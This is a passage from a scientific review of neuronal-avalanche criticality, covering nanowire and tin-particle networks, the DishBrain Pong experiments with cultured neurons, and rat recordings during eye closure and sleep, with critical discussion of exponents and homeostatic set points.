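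Here Δd is how much the gap narrows, Δw is how much the filament thins, and r_d and r_w set the speeds. This version produced power laws. In these models, then, a random arrangement of particles produces power laws only if the junctions also accumulate the effects of earlier voltages and currents. The simulated exponents, 2.1 and 2.6, were clearly larger than the measured ones, so the model explains the power-law form better than the exact exponents.

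### Avalanches near a threshold voltage

Nanowire networks can produce avalanches without being at the percolation threshold. Hochstetter and colleagues found avalanches at twice the threshold density, but they had to choose the voltage carefully. In their simulations, avalanches stayed small at 70% of the threshold voltage. At the threshold voltage, avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws, with a cut-off that moved to larger values in larger networks, as expected at a critical point. At 105% of the threshold voltage, there were too many very large avalanches to fit a power law.

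The experiment measured a real network at a voltage just above its threshold, in three runs of up to 1,000 seconds. The avalanche exponents were 2.05 for size and 2.25 for duration, close to the simulated values of 1.95 and 2.25. Below the threshold, avalanches were too weak to detect over the electrical noise. The evidence that they change from subcritical to critical to supercritical as the voltage rises therefore comes from the simulations.

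The simulated network also produced avalanches only while it was settling after the voltage was switched on, and then it stopped changing. Real networks continue to fluctuate because of noise and filament breakage. Hochstetter and colleagues suggest that these fluctuations might let the networks organize themselves, but they leave the question open. They think self-organized bistability would be a better description than self-organized criticality if power-law avalanches and very large ones coexist over long periods.

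### How much the exponents vary

In *Report on Neural-like Criticality in Ag-based Nanoparticle Networks* (2025), Adejube, Steel and colleagues tested three silver-based films at a constant 3 volts: pure silver, a silver-gold alloy, and a mixture of silver and zirconium nitride particles. As with tin, they stopped depositing material when the films began to conduct.

Michieletti, Pilati and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organized Criticality in Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks With Tunable and Local Dynamics*, studied silver nanowires at 0.1 volts. The table compares the exponents measured in all these experiments. The predicted g is (b − 1)/(a − 1), and the DCC is the distance between the predicted and fitted g.

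| Network | Source | a | b | Predicted g | Fitted g | DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin particles | Pike and colleagues | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| Silver particles | Adejube and colleagues | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| Silver-gold particles | Adejube and colleagues | 2.48 | 3.2 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| Silver and zirconium nitride | Adejube and colleagues | 1.87 | 2.77 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 0.03 |
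| Silver nanowires | Hochstetter and colleagues | 2.05 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| Silver nanowires | Michieletti and colleagues | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.00 |

None of the networks has the exponents of a branching process, which are 1.5 for a and 2 for both b and g. Caravelli and colleagues say that the exponents measured in these materials don't fit any known class of critical systems, and suggest that tunnelling combined with memory may be responsible.

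Some of the differences could come from the measurements instead. In the silver film, conductance often changed gradually, and Adejube and colleagues sampled it 100,000 times a second. They counted every change above a threshold as a separate event, so one slow switch could count as several events in a row and look like an avalanche. They acknowledge the problem and call for more adaptable thresholds. They regard the three estimates of g for this film as consistent, but the stated uncertainties are a few hundredths, much less than the gap of 0.19.

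The almost perfect agreement in Michieletti and colleagues' network is less impressive than it looks. A growth exponent near 1 means that an avalanche lasting twice as long has about twice as many events. If size is proportional to duration, a and b must be equal and the formula must give 1, whatever the mechanism. Pike and colleagues' simulation with random switching also had a growth exponent near 1, although it had no power laws.

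Michieletti and colleagues also report a branching parameter of 0.998, which they calculated from an autocorrelation time of 690 seconds. Shuffling the data removed the correlation, which rules out independent events, but experiments on the larger BrainScaleS-2 chip showed that switching between two states can also give a branching parameter close to 1.

The network had an average conductance of 0.22 G₀. A second network, made from a liquid containing about 40% more wire, averaged 73 G₀ and had few events and no reliable power laws. With so many strong paths, a switch at one junction hardly changes the voltage at the others.

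### Alternating voltage and tasks

When Hochstetter and colleagues applied an alternating voltage to their simulated network, its behaviour depended on the voltage's amplitude and frequency. They measured the Lyapunov exponent λ, the exponential rate per second at which a small difference between two copies of the network grows or, if λ is negative, shrinks. At an amplitude of 1.25 volts, λ was −2.6 at 0.1 Hz, 0.4 at 0.5 Hz and 4.1 at 0.85 Hz. In one second, a small difference shrinks to about 7% at the lowest frequency and grows about 60-fold at the highest. The filaments dissolve completely before the voltage reverses at low frequency, which erases any differences, but they don't have time to dissolve at high frequency.

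The boundary between order and chaos, at λ = 0, is different from the critical point for avalanches. Near λ = 0, avalanche sizes and durations did not follow power laws.

The researchers then used the network for reservoir computing, training a readout to turn a triangular wave into other waves. For a sine wave, which is similar to a triangular one, accuracy (where 1 is a perfect match) was at least 0.98 in ordered networks and about 0.95 in chaotic ones. Accuracy peaked at 0.86 for a square wave and 0.69 for a wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle, both when λ was between −2 and 0. The network could not double the frequency at all when λ was below about −0.5, but accuracy on that task reached 0.79 when λ was near −0.1.

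So being near the edge of chaos helped with the harder tasks but not the easiest one. But the researchers varied λ by changing the amplitude and frequency of the wave that the network had to transform, which could affect accuracy in other ways. Xu, Gottwald and Kuncic (2026), in *Intrinsic neuro-synaptic spiking dynamics and resonance in memristive networks*, simulated a similar task and found that the best frequency was about 0.13 cycles per second, just below the range where the network resonated with its input.

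Michieletti and colleagues tested real networks with a grid of 16 electrodes, applying voltage between two opposite corners and measuring it at the other 14. They used voltage ramps to set the conductance to 0.4, 0.81 or 1.81 G₀. At each setting, they applied the tests of criticality to the voltage difference between every pair of the 14 electrodes. Most pairs that passed did so at 0.81 G₀, although the network as a whole failed two of the tests. They conclude that parts of a network can be critical when the whole is not. This is possible, but with 91 pairs and only about 100 seconds of data per setting, some could have passed by chance. The pairs that passed at 0.81 G₀ also all included electrode 6 or 7, so they are not independent evidence.

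At this setting, the network transformed a sine wave into four other waves with more than 80% accuracy. The most useful signals for producing a cosine wave and for doubling the frequency came mainly from critical pairs, while the sawtooth wave relied on non-critical ones. A simpler explanation for the cosine result is that electrode 7 happened to delay the signal by 0.19 of a cycle, close to the quarter-cycle shift between a sine and a cosine. It is unclear whether criticality produced this delay.

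### How the avalanches differ from those of neurons

An avalanche in these experiments is a series of jumps in conductance. Each jump is itself a change in the connections, whereas spikes in a brain can travel through synapses that stay the same. The switch-off test for self-tuning therefore can't be used here, because freezing the junctions would stop the avalanches.

The junctions also can't fire repeatedly as neurons do. Xu and colleagues found that a constant voltage produces spike-like pulses in a simulated nanowire network, as each junction responds to switching nearby. A junction can't produce another pulse until the conducting path breaks.

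Experimenters can observe even less of the activity in these networks than in brains. In *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework*, Kasdorf, Simpson-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can precisely determine the state of a single junction. Most recordings measure only the network's total conductance, so two junctions that switch independently can look like parts of the same avalanche.

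### Is anything here homeostatic?

Caravelli and colleagues list several forms of plasticity that these networks can imitate, including short-term and structural plasticity, but homeostatic plasticity is not among them. The junctions have no target firing rate. Homeostatic plasticity makes an inactive neuron easier to excite, whereas an unused filament dissolves, which makes its junction harder to switch on.

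Nanowire junctions have a kind of set point. In Hochstetter and colleagues' model, when the voltage across a junction is too high, the junction becomes more conductive until the voltage falls to 0.01. But this regulates voltage instead of activity, and switching stops when every junction is at or below the set point. Above the network's threshold voltage, the regulation fails and the filaments on the path grow to their limit. Michieletti and colleagues' results also count against self-tuning in nanowires. Their networks stayed near the conductance that the wire density or voltage ramp had produced, whether or not the networks were critical there.

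The tin films come closer to homeostasis. When many filaments are present, the large current breaks some, and when there are few, stronger fields in the gaps create more. Pike and colleagues started simulations with 5%, 10% or 30% of the junctions switched on, and all three approached the same conductance. Real films whose conductance began above or below a range of about 1 to 6 G₀ moved into that range under voltage, and this is where the group had observed critical avalanches. The experimenters still had to choose the density of particles, but they didn't have to fine-tune the voltage.

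This is negative feedback, and it works in both directions. However, it regulates conductance, and the network need not be critical at the conductance where it settles. In the simulations, strong correlations appeared only when the speeds of filament growth and thinning, r_d and r_w, were in roughly the right ratio. Firing-rate homeostasis in neurons has the same problem. In the films, the material determines the two speeds, and tin may happen to have suitable ones.

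The experiments also give more direct evidence that the conductance returns to its range than that the film returns to criticality. A stronger test would be to start the same film below the range and then above it, recording its avalanches each time as the conductance returns. If the film tunes itself to a critical point, large avalanches should at first be rarer or more common than a power law predicts, and the distribution of avalanche sizes should approach a power law as the conductance settles.

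## Experiments on cultured neurons that play a game

Unlike nanowire networks, cultured neurons fire spikes and have homeostatic plasticity. But they usually receive almost no input, and Zierenberg and colleagues think this is why they burst. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that gives cultures input that depends on their own activity. It connects mouse or human cortical neurons to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. A later analysis found that the cultures' avalanches looked closer to critical during the game than at rest.

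### How the cells control the paddle

About a million cells grow on a chip with 26,400 electrodes, of which 1,024 record at any one time. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area deliver electrical pulses. The ball's position relative to the paddle determines which electrode is active, and the pulse rate rises from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approaches.

Every 10 milliseconds, software counts the spikes in two sets of "motor" regions and moves the paddle up or down depending on which set is more active. Few cultures are equally active in both, so the software also rescales each count towards a target of 20 Hz. This is a kind of homeostasis, but it regulates the paddle's controls rather than the neurons.

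When the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes deliver the same short burst of pulses. After a miss, the cells receive four seconds of pulses at random places and times, usually followed by a four-second pause. The ball then restarts in a random direction. This feedback is based on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. If the theory is right, the cultures should change their firing in ways that avoid misses.

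The sceptics' website The NESS (2022) objects that Pong is only a metaphor here, because the same inputs and outputs could represent many other things. This is true, but it doesn't affect whether the cultures learned.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the other 15. Mouse and human cultures both improved, and both ended ahead of three controls: chips without cells, a paddle driven by random noise, and cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation. The human cultures started out worse than the chips without cells, which makes their improvement look larger but doesn't explain why they ended ahead. The cultures seemed to start learning over again in each session.

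Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, found that cultures outperformed three standard reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. The programs had only 70 rallies to practise, about as many as a culture plays in one game, so the comparison measures how fast they learn at the beginning, not how well they can eventually play.

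### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The word ordinarily means the capacity to feel, which implies consciousness.

Thirty researchers objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). According to The Ethics Blog, published by a research-ethics centre in Uppsala, they argued that such terms misrepresent the findings and that the paper oversold its importance. In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) said that they had meant to be deflationary and had used "sentience" as a technical term, as work on the free energy principle uses "surprise" and "belief". They suggested that future papers include glossaries. The Ethics Blog also describes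 a third letter, in which three neuroethicists warned against assuming that a word keeps its technical meaning once it reaches the public.

The critics seem right to object to the word "sentience". The definition makes the claim modest, but most people who saw the title never saw the definition. By the same definition, the BrainScaleS-2 chip would arguably be sentient too, since its synapses adapt to the input it receives. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The experiments tested whether stimulation and feedback change how neurons fire, not whether the cultures have subjective experience.

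### Closer to criticality during the game

*Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* (Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 192 game sessions and 116 rest sessions from 14 cultures. In the rest sessions, the cultures still moved the paddle but received no stimulation.

They divided the recordings into 50-millisecond bins and counted each run of bins with activity above 40% of the median as an avalanche. At least half of all bins are at or above the median, so at least half belong to an avalanche unless the median is zero. Thresholds between 30% and 70% gave similar results.

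They used three measures of criticality, including the DCC and the shape-collapse error. The shape-collapse error is the difference between the growth exponent g predicted from the size and duration exponents and the value of g that makes avalanches of different durations look most like scaled copies of one another. Both measures should be 0 at a critical point.

The third was the branching parameter m, estimated in a way that allows for unrecorded neurons. If activity in one bin predicts activity k bins later with a slope of r_k, a branching process with steady input gives

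r_k = B × m^k,

where B is less than 1 if some neurons are missing from the recording. With B = 0.5 and m = 0.96, the first three slopes are 0.480, 0.461 and 0.442. Each is still 0.96 times the one before, so m can be recovered without knowing B.

All three measures were significantly closer to their critical values during the game. To test whether this depended on feedback, Habibollahi and colleagues also compared three versions of the game, using 41 cultures in all. The "stimulus" version was the standard game. In the "silent" version, the cells received no feedback pulses, and all stimulation stopped for a while after a miss. In the "no feedback" version, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued, so the cells received information about the ball but no signal of a hit or a miss.

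| Condition | DCC | m | Shape-collapse error | Hits per 100 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 2.01 | 0.914 | 0.97 | 75 |
| Stimulus | 0.31 | 0.956 | 0.59 | 90 |
| Silent | 0.22 | 0.970 | 0.60 | 87 |
| No feedback | 0.41 | 0.960 | 0.62 | 79 |

The average DCC at rest is a poor guide to a typical session, so the fall in DCC may be less dramatic than it looks. The standard error of 0.21 over 209 sessions implies a standard deviation of about 3. Since the DCC can't be negative, a few sessions with very high values must have pulled up the average. Such values arise easily because the formula for the predicted growth exponent, (b − 1)/(a − 1), divides by a number that can be close to zero. For example, with a duration exponent of 1.8, lowering the size exponent from 1.2 to 1.1 doubles the prediction from 4 to 8.

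A control analysis supports the same conclusion. Shuffling the game recordings in time destroyed the order of events and raised their DCC from 0.30 to 0.63, which is still less than a third of the average at rest. The DCC at rest therefore can't simply measure how far a culture is from criticality, unless a shuffled game recording is closer to criticality than an intact recording at rest.

Recording length may also matter. DishBrain's rest sessions lasted 10 minutes, half as long as the games, and probably contained fewer avalanches. The fitting procedure accepts a power law if its mismatch with the data is below 1/√N, where N is the number of avalanches. Halving N raises this limit by 41%, so a worse fit can pass. Cutting the game recordings to 10 minutes would show how much difference this makes.

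The other two measures also changed in the expected direction, and their averages aren't as extreme as the DCC's. But a shape-collapse error of about 0.6 is large for an exponent that usually lies between 1 and 2. There is fairly good evidence that the cultures' statistics moved closer to those of a critical system, but weaker evidence that the cultures got near a critical point.

### Critical statistics without better play

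In the version without feedback, all three measures of criticality were significantly closer to their critical values than at rest, but the cultures did not play significantly better (p = 0.085). They also played significantly worse than cultures in either version with feedback. Moving towards criticality was therefore not enough to improve their play.

A p-value of 0.085 does not rule out an improvement. The game was also slightly different, since the ball never restarted in a random direction, which could affect how often a paddle hits it by chance. Still, the direct comparisons between versions make it likely that feedback matters.

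The silent version is further evidence that criticality and performance are separate. It had the lowest DCC and the highest m, yet the standard game had the most hits. When Kagan and colleagues compared the three versions, only cultures with the standard feedback improved significantly during a session.

Habibollahi and colleagues suggest that criticality may be necessary for good performance, though not sufficient. They did not test this. A test would require keeping a culture away from criticality, for example with a drug that weakens inhibition, while still giving it feedback.

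Across sessions in the main comparison, performance correlated only weakly with the three measures (−0.13 for the DCC, −0.17 for the shape-collapse error and 0.24 for m). These correlations account for 2% to 6% of the variation in performance. They also combine game and rest sessions, which differ in both criticality and performance. Based on the reported p-values, this difference alone should produce correlations of roughly 0.06 to 0.10 in size, a little under half the size of those reported. Firing rates could explain some of the rest, since Kagan and colleagues found that more active cultures played better.

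The p-values themselves are probably too small. Habibollahi and colleagues treated every session as independent, although many came from the same culture.

### Does this contradict the homeostatic model?

Zierenberg and colleagues' model predicts that input makes a bursting culture more subcritical. In DishBrain, m rose when the cells received input.

The length of the games explains part of the conflict. If homeostasis has a time constant of 24 hours, it completes only about 1.4% of its adjustment during a 20-minute game. The experiment therefore doesn't test the prediction, which is about what happens after the synapses have adapted.

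The short duration explains why m did not fall, but not why it rose from 0.914 to at least 0.956. The model predicts that if the synapses stay the same, extra input produces more spikes and leaves m unchanged, so something else must have caused the rise.

Perhaps m did not change. The method for estimating it assumes steady input, but DishBrain's input varies. Pulses speed up and slow down as the ball moves, and in the standard game random pulses and a pause replace them after each miss. A culture plays about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, so this cycle takes around 17 seconds. Even with fixed synapses, such slow changes in input would raise the estimate of m.

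The numbers fit this explanation. With 50-millisecond bins, the branching formula gives an autocorrelation time of 0.56 seconds for an m of 0.914, 1.1 seconds for 0.956 and 1.6 seconds for 0.970. The silent version, which had the longest breaks in stimulation, also had the longest autocorrelation time.

Shuffling the recordings can't rule this out because it also removes the timing of the input. The motor regions, which received no pulses directly, showed the same shift towards criticality. But their activity was more strongly correlated with the sensory area's during the game, so slow changes in the input could have reached them through the sensory area. Researchers could check this by applying the recorded pulses to a simulated network with a fixed m and seeing whether the estimate rises by a similar amount.

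Bursting could explain the other half of the conflict, the apparently subcritical state at rest. Some of the resting cultures had many small avalanches and a separate group of large ones, much like Zierenberg and colleagues' bursting networks. The estimated m of 0.914 per 50 milliseconds more likely reflects how long bursts last than how strongly one spike drives the next, so the cultures could be bursting at rest, as the model predicts, even with an estimate below 1. Taken at face value, the estimate equals about 0.993 per 4 milliseconds, which would put the resting cultures closer to criticality than the visual cortex of Zierenberg and colleagues' cat, at 0.98.

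Stimulation might also have made the avalanches look more critical by breaking up bursts through short-term depression, as Yamamoto and colleagues proposed for their cultures. At rest, DishBrain cultures whose avalanche sizes varied more evenly had a lower DCC than cultures with two distinct groups of sizes. This is consistent with the idea, but nobody has tested whether depression was responsible.

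Habibollahi and colleagues describe the shift as self-organization. They did not set the strength of the synapses, but the cultures reached their new state only when the researchers stimulated them. The experiment doesn't show that a slow process returns a culture to the critical point after a disturbance moves it away.

### What happens after stimulation

Ikeda and colleagues looked for such a return in *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity* (2025), which paired a simulated spiking network with eight cultures of rat neurons. Their criticality index compares avalanche sizes with a fitted power law. The index is negative for a subcritical network, positive for a supercritical one and close to 0 at the critical point.

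In the simulation, the index of a critical network fell below zero during stimulation and recovered within two hours. Simulated networks that started subcritical or supercritical were closer to critical 12 hours after stimulation than before it.

The researchers write in the paper's introduction that stimulation also disrupted the critical state in the cultures, but their reported results don't support this. They measured the cultures' firing rates and how long activity retained information about a stimulus, and they state that they did not observe the disruption and recovery seen in the simulation. The account of these simulations above is therefore wrong to repeat the claim that the cultures showed a similar recovery.

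Twenty-four hours after the repeated stimulation, the cultures retained information about a stimulus for longer, but this effect had disappeared by 48 hours. In the simulated network, the effect lasted throughout the 12 hours after stimulation. Ikeda and colleagues don't know whether their model lacks something important or whether the cultures varied too much.

Another difference is that Habibollahi and colleagues analysed DishBrain activity while the cells were receiving pulses, whereas the simulated network recovered after stimulation had stopped. Recording DishBrain cultures immediately after a game would help to compare the two. As in the proposed test with light-stimulated cultures, a return to resting values within seconds would count against homeostasis as the cause.

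### Stimulation during development

A longer experiment suggests that cultures don't need structured input to develop avalanches that look critical. In *Emergence of Deviance Detection in Cortical Cultures Through Maturation, Criticality, and Early Experience*, Zhang, Yaron and colleagues (2026) stimulated six cultures in five sessions between days 10 and 30 and left six others unstimulated over the same period. The distribution of avalanche sizes moved towards a power law in both groups, with no significant difference in how it developed.

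This fits the older view that cultures become more critical as they mature, which the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* also supports. It counts against the stronger reading of the DishBrain results, that criticality arises only when a culture receives structured information. It is a weak test of the homeostatic model, though. Each session consisted of a few five-minute runs, so the cells received pulses for less than 1% of the three weeks, and with six cultures per group, the experiment could detect only a large difference.

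Zhang and colleagues also followed seven other cultures from day 10 to day 30 to see when they developed deviance detection. A culture with this ability responds more strongly to a pulse that interrupts a repetitive sequence than to the same pulse when it is one of many equally common pulses. Deviance detection appeared from day 15, while the avalanches were changing from subcritical to nearly critical. It was stronger in cultures with roughly power-law avalanches, but some non-critical cultures had it too, so critical dynamics were not necessary for it. In the Pong experiments, critical dynamics were not enough for a culture to play the game.

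## Recordings from animals during sensory deprivation and sleep

A cortex that produces critical avalanches may be holding itself near the critical point, or its synapses may just happen to have suitable strengths, with nothing to correct them if they change. To tell which, researchers have to disturb the cortex and see whether it returns to criticality, as it should if criticality is a set point. A return is stronger evidence if it happens while the disturbance continues, because activity could recover without any correction once the disturbance ends. Rats have provided a clear case of this, which the stimulated cultures never did.

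### One closed eye

In 2019, Zhengyu Ma, Keith Hengen and two colleagues published recordings of individual neurons in the visual cortex of freely moving rats (WashU's news release calls them mice). They followed the neurons for up to nine days. The avalanches stayed close to critical through cycles of light and dark before the researchers closed one eye in the rats.

Zeraati and colleagues report that the DCC rose soon after the eye closed and was back to its baseline by 48 hours. The average firing rate of the excitatory neurons began to fall only after about a day, reached its lowest point at 37 hours and recovered by 84 hours. The eye was still closed when the DCC recovered, so the cortex must have adjusted to the change in its input.

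On the first day, firing rates were normal but the DCC was high, and at 48 hours the DCC was normal but firing rates were still low. The firing rate alone therefore did not determine how close the cortex was to criticality. Firing-rate homeostasis can't easily explain the recovery either, because it doesn't adjust neurons that are already firing at their target rate, and the DCC returned to normal long before the rates did.

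These are averages over excitatory neurons, so they could have missed relevant changes. Some neurons could have fired faster and others slower, with each then starting its own correction. Inhibitory neurons, which largely accounted for criticality in Ma and colleagues' models, might also have made the adjustment. The inhibitory plasticity in Yang and colleagues' network is one candidate mechanism, because it responds to how closely spikes coincide as well as to how often neurons fire.

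The recovery is good evidence that the cortex regulates something that affects its avalanches, but weaker evidence that it regulates its distance from the critical point. The DCC would also return to its usual value if inhibition regained its usual strength for some other reason.

### Why the cortex moved the wrong way

The branching parameter and the avalanche sizes show whether a network is subcritical or supercritical, which a high DCC does not. Both indicated that the rats' cortex had become subcritical, whereas simple homeostatic models predict that it would become supercritical.

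Suppose external input causes 2% of the spikes in Zierenberg and colleagues' model, so that m = 0.98, and closing the eye halves this input. Since the firing rate is r = h/(1 − m), where h is the external input, the rate should halve immediately while m stays the same. Over the next few days, homeostasis should strengthen the synapses until m reaches 0.99 and the rate returns to normal. In the rats, m fell first and the rate stayed the same. According to the formula, a fall in m from 0.98 to 0.96 at a constant rate would require the external input to double, but closing an eye should reduce it.

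Ma and colleagues attribute the delay in firing rates to excitation and inhibition reacting to the closed eye at different speeds. Signals from the eye drive inhibitory neurons as well as excitatory ones. If this inhibition fades quickly, the excitatory neurons lose some inhibition at about the same time as they lose some excitation. Their firing rate could then stay level for a day even though each spike triggers fewer others. Zierenberg and colleagues' model has no inhibitory neurons, so it can't behave this way.

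This explanation is plausible, but two processes with adjustable speeds could fit many different sequences of events. Testing it would require measuring excitation and inhibition separately during the first two days. Zeraati and colleagues suggest that the later recovery may have occurred because the visual cortex coupled more strongly to other brain areas, which would make up for some of the lost input.

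### A disturbance that happens every day

In 2024, Yifan Xu, Hengen and two colleagues published 10- to 14-day recordings from the visual cortex of eight freely moving rats during ordinary waking and sleep. The DCC was higher after the rats had spent more time awake and lower after they had slept more. In the dark, the DCC rose with the time a rat spent moving around, but not with the time it spent quietly awake.

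Time of day didn't explain these differences, and the DCC did not differ significantly between light and darkness. Firing rates had no clear relation to how long the rats had been awake or asleep, so the DCC again changed without a matching change in firing rates.

Neurons tend to fire in a different pattern during sleep, which might alter the avalanches even if the connections stayed the same. The researchers therefore also analyzed only the hours in which the rats were mostly awake. The DCC was still lower when the rats had slept more in the previous two hours, which makes it much more likely that sleep has an effect that lasts after waking.

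In rats kept awake for 90 minutes, the DCC rose significantly between the start and the end of this period. The rise was similar in both halves of the 24-hour day, and firing rates stayed about the same. This is evidence that waking causes the rise. But keeping an animal awake usually means stimulating it, so the stimulation might matter more than the lost sleep.

The DCC predicted whether a rat would soon be asleep or awake better than the rat's recent behaviour or its slow-wave activity, the electrical rhythm that researchers usually use to measure the need for sleep. The group concluded that restoring criticality is a core function of sleep. The prediction fits this idea but doesn't establish it, because something else that builds up during waking could raise both the DCC and the need for sleep.

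### Does waking push the brain above or below the critical point?

The rats' DCC can't answer this question because it doesn't show the direction of a deviation from criticality. Studies of people mostly suggest that long waking pushes the brain towards the supercritical side. *Fading signatures of critical brain dynamics during sustained wakefulness in humans* (2013) found that the power laws in scalp recordings became more disturbed the longer people stayed awake, and that sleep restored them. Large events also became more common, suggesting too much excitation.

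*Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation* (2026) reports a similar trend in 26 people who stayed awake for 36 hours and had seven brain scans. The scans measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect and slow sign of neural activity. The branching ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.08. Areas involved in vision, touch and movement changed most, while the limbic network, which is involved in emotion and memory, stayed close to criticality. Weakening inhibition in a simulated network was enough to produce a shift in the same direction.

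The figure of 1.08 is more safely read as a sign that activity spread more easily than before. It can't mean that activity kept growing by 8% per time step, because activity would then double every nine steps. The change followed how sleepy people felt but had little relation to lapses of attention, which weakens the view that tired people perform badly because they move away from criticality.

*Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* (2020) describes a study of patients with electrodes placed directly on the brain. Their branching parameter was below the critical value of 1 while they were awake. Their brains moved closer to criticality in slow-wave sleep and away from it again in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. However, the avalanche sizes failed stricter tests for a power law, as did the signals in another small study of waking and sleep.

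These results are hard to combine into one account. If a brain starts the day at m = 0.98 and becomes more excitable, it should first get closer to the critical point and move away only after passing it. So the DCC of a rat kept awake should fall before it rises. Tracking both m and the DCC through a long period of waking would show whether this happens.

Ikeda and colleagues think sleep may correct deviations from the critical point in both directions, as spontaneous activity did in their simulations. They contrast this with an earlier model in which sleep gives the brain a safety margin below the supercritical range. If the earlier model is right, sleep serves to keep the brain away from the critical point, at least on one side.

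### The case for a single set point

In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* (2025), Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew argue that development, plasticity and homeostasis all bring the healthy brain to criticality. Brains differ greatly from one another and change constantly, but evolution favours those that process information well, and criticality maximizes many features of information processing. Hengen and Shew reviewed 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024 and concluded that a simple choice of method, unrelated to the underlying activity, caused the long dispute over whether brains are critical.

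Even if they are right about the method, most such datasets can show only that brains are often near criticality. The claim that criticality is a set point depends on the far fewer experiments that disturb a brain and follow its recovery.

Hengen and Shew explained their reasoning more fully on Paul Middlebrooks's podcast, in *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (Middlebrooks, 2025). They think criticality matters most for learning. A brain can't know in advance which neurons it will need to link, so it benefits from a state in which activity can connect almost any of them. Once an animal has mastered a repetitive task, it no longer needs this flexibility. Hengen said that the motor cortex of a rat pressing a lever for the 25,000th time probably isn't critical, but that animals return to criticality as soon as they walk away from the task.

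In support, Hengen described recordings from young ferrets that watched the same moving pattern for 8 to 12 hours. The closer a ferret's visual cortex was to criticality beforehand, the more its neurons came to prefer that pattern. Distance from criticality accounted for 99% of the variation in how much the neurons changed. Hengen did not say how many ferrets there were, and a fit this close means much less if there were only a few. He also said that mice learned to hunt cockroaches in about a fifth of the usual time after his laboratory altered their sleep to strengthen near-critical activity. He did not describe the method because the work was unpublished. Altered sleep could help learning in other ways, so the experiment would need to show that the change in criticality was responsible.

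The theory is more realistic if it allows the brain to leave its set point during familiar tasks, but it is also harder to refute. A recording that shows criticality supports the theory, but one that doesn't may only mean that the animal was doing something routine. The theory is testable only if it predicts when the brain will leave its set point and how soon it will return. The lever-pressing example makes such a prediction, at least roughly.

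Critics have long objected that living tissue is too messy to sit exactly at a critical point. Hengen answered that a healthy person's temperature can be off by a tenth of a degree without anyone doubting that the body regulates it. Shew added that the benefits of criticality fade gradually as a network moves away from the critical point, which seems right. The chip experiments showed that a network just below that point can still retain information about its input for a long time.

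Shew also argued that criticality isn't a single point, because a brain has thousands of parameters and a large volume of their possible combinations is critical. This claim is too strong for most of the models described so far. In Sormunen and colleagues' network, for example, the critical states form a surface, which contains many combinations but has no volume. A network chosen at random would almost certainly not be on that surface, so something still has to bring it there.

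### The case for staying slightly below

The main alternative is that the cortex normally operates in the reverberating regime, just below the critical point. Zeraati and colleagues expect this because a living cortex always receives some input, and they say that recordings from several species consistently support it. Their evidence includes Ma and colleagues' rat recordings, which are therefore cited in support of both views.

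The two views differ less than they seem to. If a brain returns to m = 0.98 after every disturbance, it has a set point, and Hengen would presumably count that value as close enough to criticality. The remaining dispute is whether the brain regulates its distance from the critical point or whether that distance follows from its input and target firing rate.

A lasting change in input could help decide this. If the input halves permanently, as in the example of the closed eye, Zierenberg and colleagues' theory predicts that activity will eventually take twice as long to fade. If the brain regulates m directly, the fading time should return to its old value. The recovery of the DCC in Ma and colleagues' rats favours the second outcome, but the DCC is probably too imprecise to detect such a small shift in m. Comparing the fading time before the eye closed with the fading time after firing rates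 recovered would be a better test, provided other brain areas had not replaced the missing input.

The debate continued in late 2026, when Erdi and Ribeiro (2026) called the idea of a critical brain influential but "continuously debated" in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*. New recordings also cast doubt on both sides' frequent assumption that a cortical area has a single distance from criticality. In *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) imaged thousands of neurons across the visual cortex of awake mice and separated their activity into overlapping avalanches. They found several subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. The avalanches linked to arousal, the animal's level of alertness, spread most widely and were closest to critical.

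Stefens and colleagues argue that recording from a small area misses these overlapping avalanches and makes the cortex look more subcritical than it is. Mixing subnetworks can have a similar effect. Suppose two independent subnetworks fluctuate equally strongly, one with m = 0.90 and the other with m = 0.99. A researcher who adds up their spikes and compares successive time bins will estimate m at about 0.945, which is wrong for both. Some of the evidence for a subcritical cortex could come from averages like this. But the same finding is a problem for the idea of a single set point, because homeostasis would have to hold different subnetworks at different distances from criticality, or regulate only some of them.

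## Avalanche statistics in systems that are not critical or are very simple

Avalanche statistics don't always reflect how neurons drive one another, though the dispute over whether the cortex is at a critical point or just below it assumes that they do. Noise can produce the same statistics without a network. Some systems that really are critical, such as a magnet at the right temperature, are far too simple for us to learn much about brains from them.

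### Power laws from noise

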